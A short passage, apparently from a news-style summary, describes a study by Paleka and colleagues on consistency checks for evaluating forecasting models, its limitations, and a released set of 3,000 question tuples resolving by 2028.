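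Paleka and colleagues warn that weights chosen for measuring consistency may stop working once developers train models to improve the score. They suggest that a second model could look for checks the first is likely to fail. All the outcomes in their study were known within months, so it is uncertain whether the same checks predict accuracy over longer periods. They have published 3,000 tuples built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, when testers will be able to repeat the comparison.
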